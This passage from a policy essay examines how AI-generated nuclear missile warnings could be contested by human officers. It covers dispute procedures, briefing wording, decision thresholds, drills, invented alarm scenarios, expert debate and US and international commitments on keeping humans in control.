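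Sample size would be the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of false alarms accepted, the researchers would need about 82 false alarms for each display. A centre with five crews that ran one surprise false alarm per crew each month would take almost three years to compare two displays, without testing any missed attacks. Several centres, or allies who staff the same kinds of radar, could share the work.

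## What should happen when an officer disputes the machine

An officer's doubt has no effect unless there is a procedure for reporting it to someone who can act on it. The Soviet operators who saw no missile in the satellite picture in 1983 had no such procedure. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call human control a façade when a person approves the machine's output without a real chance to check it or disagree.

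### Who may lower an assessment

The American rules are secret, so outsiders can only compare the options using hypothetical numbers. Suppose two officers judge each alarm separately, using the sensor check from the earlier invented exercise, and each accepts 89% of real attacks and 11% of false alarms. If either officer can lower the assessment alone, 79% of real attacks and about 1% of false alarms keep their full strength. If both must agree to lower it, 99% of real attacks and 21% of false alarms do. These figures assume that the officers err independently, but two people looking at the same screen often make the same mistakes.

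A procedure can avoid that choice by separating the right to object from the right to decide. Any officer could mark the assessment as disputed, only NORAD's commander could change its level, and nobody could remove the mark. The officer would pick a reason from a short list, such as "the heat source is not climbing", "radar should have a track and does not" or "both reports come from one program". A second person could check each of these in seconds. An objection without a reason would go into the log but not up the chain of command. This rule would hardly have limited Petrov, since the number of missiles and the newness of the system would both be on the list.

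### What the president hears

The president gets a spoken summary, and summaries tend to shrink dissents. In October 2002 the classified American intelligence estimate on Iraq recorded that the State and Energy departments did not think Iraq's aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The public version said only that "some" specialists doubted the tubes were for enrichment, without naming the departments.

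A fixed form of words would protect the dissent better than a written annex. Whoever briefs the president would read the message exactly as the warning centre sent it, for example: "Attack reported, disputed. The heat source is not climbing. Radar can check in five minutes." That takes about six seconds. If NORAD's commander has overruled the officer, the president should still hear the dissent, along with the commander's reason.

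Leaders would soon ignore the phrase if it came with every warning. That is unlikely, because few alarms reach them. The risk is greater for crews lower down, who handle thousands of events a month.

### What to assume while the dispute is open

The chain of command also needs a rule for the minutes before anyone knows who is right. Let p be the probability of an attack, M the harm of launching on a false alarm, and L the extra harm of waiting when the attack is real. Launching does less expected harm than waiting only if

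p · L > (1 − p) · M, which means p > M / (M + L).

L is mainly the loss of the missiles that the warheads would destroy in their silos, since the harm of the attack itself happens either way. If a mistaken nuclear war would be 100 times worse than that loss, p has to exceed 99% to justify a launch. The earlier infrared alarm at the crisis rate gave a 91% chance of attack, which justifies a launch only for someone who thinks a mistaken war would be less than about ten times worse than losing the missiles.

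Precautions should be weighed differently, because taking them on a false alarm does very little harm. While a dispute is open, commanders should telephone the sensor crews, open the conference, wake the president and move him, but treat the warning as too weak to launch on. The Joint Chiefs' order after the 1980 alarms was similar. Since the option to launch under attack becomes available at medium or high confidence, the simplest way to write the rule is to keep a disputed warning below medium.

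The rule needs a limit, or one confused or disloyal officer could disarm the land-based missiles by entering a dispute. Once infrared and radar sensors have both reported the launch through separate channels, the dispute should stay attached to the warning but no longer keep it at a lower level. Precautions also carry a risk, because the other side may see them and think an attack is more likely.

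### Protecting the officer afterwards

Amoroso and colleagues describe the fear of personal blame as a strong reason for operators not to override a machine. An inquiry could reduce that fear by holding officers who disputed the machine and officers who agreed with it to the same standard, which is whether their judgment was reasonable given what the screen showed at the time. The software would have to save what the screen showed, since Petrov's investigators faulted him for not keeping a log when he had no free hand to write one. American aviation offers a partial model. Since the 1970s, pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a NASA office have usually escaped a fine or a suspended licence.

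The US military continuously vets nuclear crews under its Personnel Reliability Program, and officers would stop disputing warnings if they suspected that frequent disputes would count against them. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), expects the programme to need a wider scope as AI spreads through nuclear command, partly because some people's behaviour has changed after dealing with AI systems. Supervisors should worry at least as much about an officer who has never disputed anything, including the false alarms planted in drills, as about one who disputes often.

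Other people share responsibility for a wrong label. At CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who used to work at the Pentagon, argued that accountability always comes back to the person who makes the decision. But when the moderator asked whether investigators could always trace who was responsible for what AI had contributed to the information, she said no. Amoroso and colleagues want governments to assign these responsibilities in advance, from design to operation. In a warning centre, one named person would answer for approving the model, another for the alarm threshold and another for the base rate.

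### Drills and a pass mark

Officers will seldom use a dispute procedure on a live warning, so they have to learn it in drills. Airport security already trains screeners this way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A warning centre can't put simulated missiles on live consoles without risking a repeat of 1979, when a training scenario caused a false alarm at NORAD. Crews would have to run the drills on duplicate consoles elsewhere while a different crew kept the real watch. They would know that nothing was at stake, but not which shift would bring an alarm or whether it would represent a real attack or a false alarm.

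Amoroso and colleagues want training to foster "reflective skepticism", not just familiarity with the system. The drills need both true and false alarms, or crews could get perfect scores by doubting everything. Some drills should also put the fault in one of the checking aids, such as a provenance line that marks test data as live, so that officers don't transfer their trust from the model to the checks.

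The same drills could decide whether a system is fit to enter service. The Federation of American Scientists reports that experts at its February 2026 meeting wanted to test people and software together, because a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly poor at the next. A workable pass mark would require that, within two minutes, crews reject or dispute at least 90% of planted false alarms that the sensor data contradict, and pass on at least 95% of planted attacks without rejecting them. Crews would also have to do no worse on either measure than those using the old system. A crew could meet the first requirement by disputing everything, so the test should count a dispute over a planted attack as an error whenever the display showed enough evidence to confirm the attack.

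To show with 95% confidence that crews meet these marks, testers need 29 false alarms and 59 attacks without a single error. Five crews that each ran two drills a month would take almost nine months. The test would also fail many good systems, because crews that catch 97% of false alarms would get through 29 without a mistake only 41% of the time. Allowing two errors in 61 false alarms gives the same assurance and raises that chance to 72%, but takes longer. If a supplier changed its model every three months, testing would never finish. The Space Force could require the full test only for versions that change the label on some recorded event, and accept fewer updates.

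No such standard seems to exist. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Federation of American Scientists, 2025) reports that attendees at an earlier workshop knew of no American process or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into these systems. The Pentagon's operational testing office would probably run the tests, but this year's budget request cuts its proposed budget by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

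### Two alarms on one display

Here are two invented alarms, both during a crisis, on a display with all four aids. In the false one, the machine again labels the burning gas well from the earlier example "missile, 97%". In the real one, 40 missiles leave their silos just after an enemy laser has blinded one of the two satellites watching the field.

| Aid | Gas fire | Real attack | Ready after |
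|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor checks | Two satellites: yes. Lasting heat: yes. Climbing: no. Radar: too early | Two satellites: one unavailable. Lasting heat: yes. Climbing: yes. Radar: too early | One minute for climbing, about seven for radar |
| Provenance | Live; two satellites, one program; model four days old | Live; one satellite; the other lost 40 seconds earlier, no maintenance due | Five seconds |
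| Chance of attack, peacetime and crisis rates | 1%, 91% | 0.1%, 50% | Five seconds |
| Rivals still standing | Fire | Satellite fault, tampering, limited strike | Just over a minute |

The percentages come from the label alone, before the sensor checks. The percentages for the real attack are lower because an alarm from one satellite is assumed to be a tenth as strong as an alarm from two.

For the first minute of the gas fire, the officer has good reason to believe the label, because two satellites detect heat and the crisis figure for the chance of an attack is 91%. By the end of that minute a real missile would be 20 to 30 km up, and the climbing check changes from "too early" to "no". If a heat source that stays on the ground is 1,000 times more likely with a fire than with a launch, the chance of an attack drops from 91% to 1%. She marks the warning as disputed at about 70 seconds,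 which leaves 50 seconds to telephone the satellite crew and report. She was already suspicious because of the new model and the shared program, but those alone could not have shown whether the warning was false.

The real attack is harder to judge because a missing second satellite looks very much like the fault she has practised spotting. The provenance line stops her from rejecting the warning. It shows that the second satellite stopped reporting with no maintenance due, which an attacker might well arrange, rather than that it was working and detected nothing. She can't rule out a satellite fault within two minutes, so she reports a launch detected by one satellite and marks the confirmation as missing. Radar picks up the missiles at about minute eight, and the crew reports again at minute ten, with 16 minutes left before the last useful order.

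What an error costs depends mostly on the missile's flight time.

| What the crew does | Missile with a 30-minute flight | Submarine missile with an 8-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a false alarm | Radar should contradict it by minute ten, 16 minutes before the last useful order | Commanders have about one minute to notice that a coastal radar has no track |
| Rejects a real attack | Commanders lose about seven minutes of preparation | The option to launch is gone, and the president may not reach safety |
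| Passes it on as disputed | Precautions start, and a launch waits for radar | Precautions start, and there is probably no launch before impact |

The aids therefore work quickly enough to help the crew when the missile is land-based. The list of rival explanations comes last and adds the least, because the checks have already ruled out most of them. For a submarine missile fired from close by, the climbing check takes one of the crew's two minutes, and the dispute rule in effect prevents a launch before impact unless a coastal radar confirms the track.

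### Other answers to the same problem

Contestable displays are only one possible policy. In their favor, officers with separate sensor data rejected false alarms within minutes in 1979 and 1980, and a small set of rule-based checks needs few resources and works alongside any model. But Amoroso and colleagues argue that checking can use up the time AI was supposed to save. People have to check every output because even a very accurate system makes rare mistakes, nobody can predict which cases it will get wrong, and a false alarm could start a war. If the model is opaque, understanding its reasons takes even longer.

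Their objection is strong against a display that requires the officer to study the model's reasoning, and weaker against one that has the officer check whether a second satellite detected a plume. It also counts against one of the main arguments for using AI. Mineiro told the CSIS audience that faster processing would give people more time to decide, in a window she put at 25 to 30 minutes. But the satellite report and the crew's check together take about three minutes in the earlier timetable, so software that did both instantly could save at most that much. The missile would not rise above the radar's horizon any sooner, and most of the uncertainty about a land-based attack lasts until it does.

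Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who opposed Mineiro, would keep AI out of judgments like these. He argued that nobody has training data for nuclear war, and that a system might look reliable throughout peacetime and then fail in the crisis it was built for. He said self-driving cars improved by having accidents on real roads, but nuclear command cannot learn that way. Better explanations would change his mind only if engineers could actually see why a model gave its answer, which he thinks is a long way off. Participants in the 2025 workshop drew a similar line and were less concerned about outputs that people can check without time pressure.

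Mineiro replied that AI is already in use across nearly the whole system, including missile warning. She was using a broad legal definition that covers any machine that makes predictions for goals set by humans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States uses older, rule-based AI to fuse warning data and is probably still exploring machine learning. Banning everything Mineiro calls AI would remove software that crews have relied on for decades, and even a ban limited to machine-learning models would remove the Space Force's new filter for false tracks.

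Scharre's own test gives a more workable boundary. He accepts AI for repeatable tasks with plenty of data and clear right answers, such as recognising a mobile missile launcher in an image. Identifying a missile can pass that test because satellites have recorded thousands of rocket plumes, but identifying an attack cannot, because there are no examples. A learned model could then label tracks, while people and simple rules assessed whether they showed an attack. Keeping these roles separate would take continuing effort, since people tend to find new uses for tools. The 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists suggests that a tool approved for a support task should need new testing and authorisation before it moves to a riskier one.

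Other experts worry more about the people than the machine. Austin Long of MIT, in a paper for the same 2026 meeting, judged the risk of an AI false alarm to be "likely modest" compared with that of today's semi-automated system. He gives no rates for either, so this is expert opinion. Human error is easier to document. Scharre himself recalled that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country without noticing. The debate's discussant, Chris Andrews, took this as an argument for giving people automated help.

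With the invented detector, an officer's doubts would do far more harm in a crisis than in peacetime. At the crisis rate, 10 million events would produce 990 detected attacks and 100 false alarms. An officer who accepts 89% of the attacks and 11% of the false alarms would stop 89 false alarms and reject 109 real attacks. At the peacetime rate of one attack in 10 million events, she would stop the same 89 false alarms but reject a real attack only about once in every 90 million events. The case for accepting the machine's warnings therefore looks strongest in a crisis, but the detector's 99% success rate against attacks would come from a simulator, and a real crisis would expose any mistakes in it. An officer who can only mark a warning as disputed would also do less damage than one who can reject it, because radar may still confirm the attack in time.

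The remaining policy is to stop relying on launch under attack, which would give everyone more time regardless of the software. Attendees at the 2025 workshop pointed out that governments can create decision time without AI, and the report recommends comparing AI with changes of doctrine before installing it. Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy at Stanford University, argued in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) that short deadlines make cyber attacks on nuclear systems more dangerous. The same applies to any corrupted warning that nobody has time to check. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while keeping the ability to do it. Participants in the 2026 meeting also saw value in slowness, because diplomacy through human channels gives each side time to hold back.

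Defenders of the option reply that full silos would then tempt an enemy to strike, and Congress has made that problem harder to remove. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the defence act signed in December 2025 moved into standing law the requirement to deploy at least 400 intercontinental missiles, all of which sit in fixed silos. A president who planned to wait would also need communications that survive the first strike. Long notes that the Soviet Union, which lacked both a clear line of succession and trust between its civilian leaders and the military, built Perimetr, a system that could enable a launch without further orders once certain conditions were met. A government that gave up launching on warning without fixing its communications might turn to similar automation.

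But for a submarine missile with an eight-minute flight, this is the only one of the four policies that adds any time. A president could adopt it without buying anything and apply it first to disputed warnings.

### What governments have promised

Most official commitments protect the decision to launch. The table shows how far each one also reaches the information behind it.

| Text | Status | The decision | The information behind it |
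|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy | Human in the loop | Yes, through the word "informing" |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Political statement | Human control | No |
| US defence act for 2025, section 1638 | Law, stating a policy | Human action to carry out the president's decisions | Only through general nuclear safeguards |
| US report to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty conference, May 2026 | Policy | Human in the loop "in all cases" | Yes, through "informing" |
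| Senate committee draft for 2027 | Not law | AI may not decide to launch | Possibly, through records and monitoring data |
| Slotkin bill, 2026 | Not law | AI may not execute a launch | Not in its nuclear clause |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Not law | Treats nuclear command as high-consequence | Yes, by category |

The 2022 review committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use, as quoted by Common Dreams. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that the Trump administration kept the word "informing" in its May 2026 report. Of the commitments in force, these two come closest to covering a missile warning. But an officer who reads the machine's label aloud to the next person is also a human in the loop, and neither commitment guarantees that she can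 test the label first.

Congress used narrower words in Section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2025. The section protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions, as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. It also protects the checking of messages from command authorities, but these are orders sent down the chain of command, whereas warnings go up it. The heading, recorded in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, calls the section a "sense of Congress", a form that usually states a view without creating enforceable duties. Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the section, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while people keep the decision on use.

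The following year added little on this point. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025) records that a House committee asked the defense secretary to report by the end of 2025 on plans to bring AI into nuclear command and control. The Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing AI models among the main AI provisions of the final act, but the framework is a general measure for the Pentagon.

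The bills for 2027 go further. Liang describes a Senate committee draft that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Its broader rules on military AI and autonomous weapons would require adequate monitoring data for operators, records of how a system selected its targets, and a repository of failures and near misses. A warning classifier doesn't select targets, so these duties might not apply to it unless Congress said so. Senator Slotkin's bill (2026) bars AI from "the execution of launching or detonating" a weapon, which comes after every judgment a warning officer makes. Senator Gillibrand's bill (2026) puts any AI use relating to nuclear command, control and communications in its high-consequence category, along with decision support in time-sensitive operations. AI-generated missile warnings would fit both descriptions.

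None of these was law by mid-November 2026. The House passed its defence bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in protest at the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final version.

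International promises, such as the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi, are less specific. According to the 2025 workshop, four of the five major nuclear powers have accepted that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but there is no agreed account of what this means in practice. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia has separately called human control over weapons with AI an important constraint. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards.

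Amoroso and colleagues propose wording that would cover AI-generated warnings. It would require that human decision-makers be "in a position to assess the veracity" of what the AI has inferred, and be able to filter its advice. They would prefer to put it in a treaty or, failing that, in national doctrine and military manuals. They also ask whether a state that strikes because it sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack can claim self-defence, a legal question few scholars have explored. A record of an officer's dispute and her commanders' response would be important evidence in answering that question.
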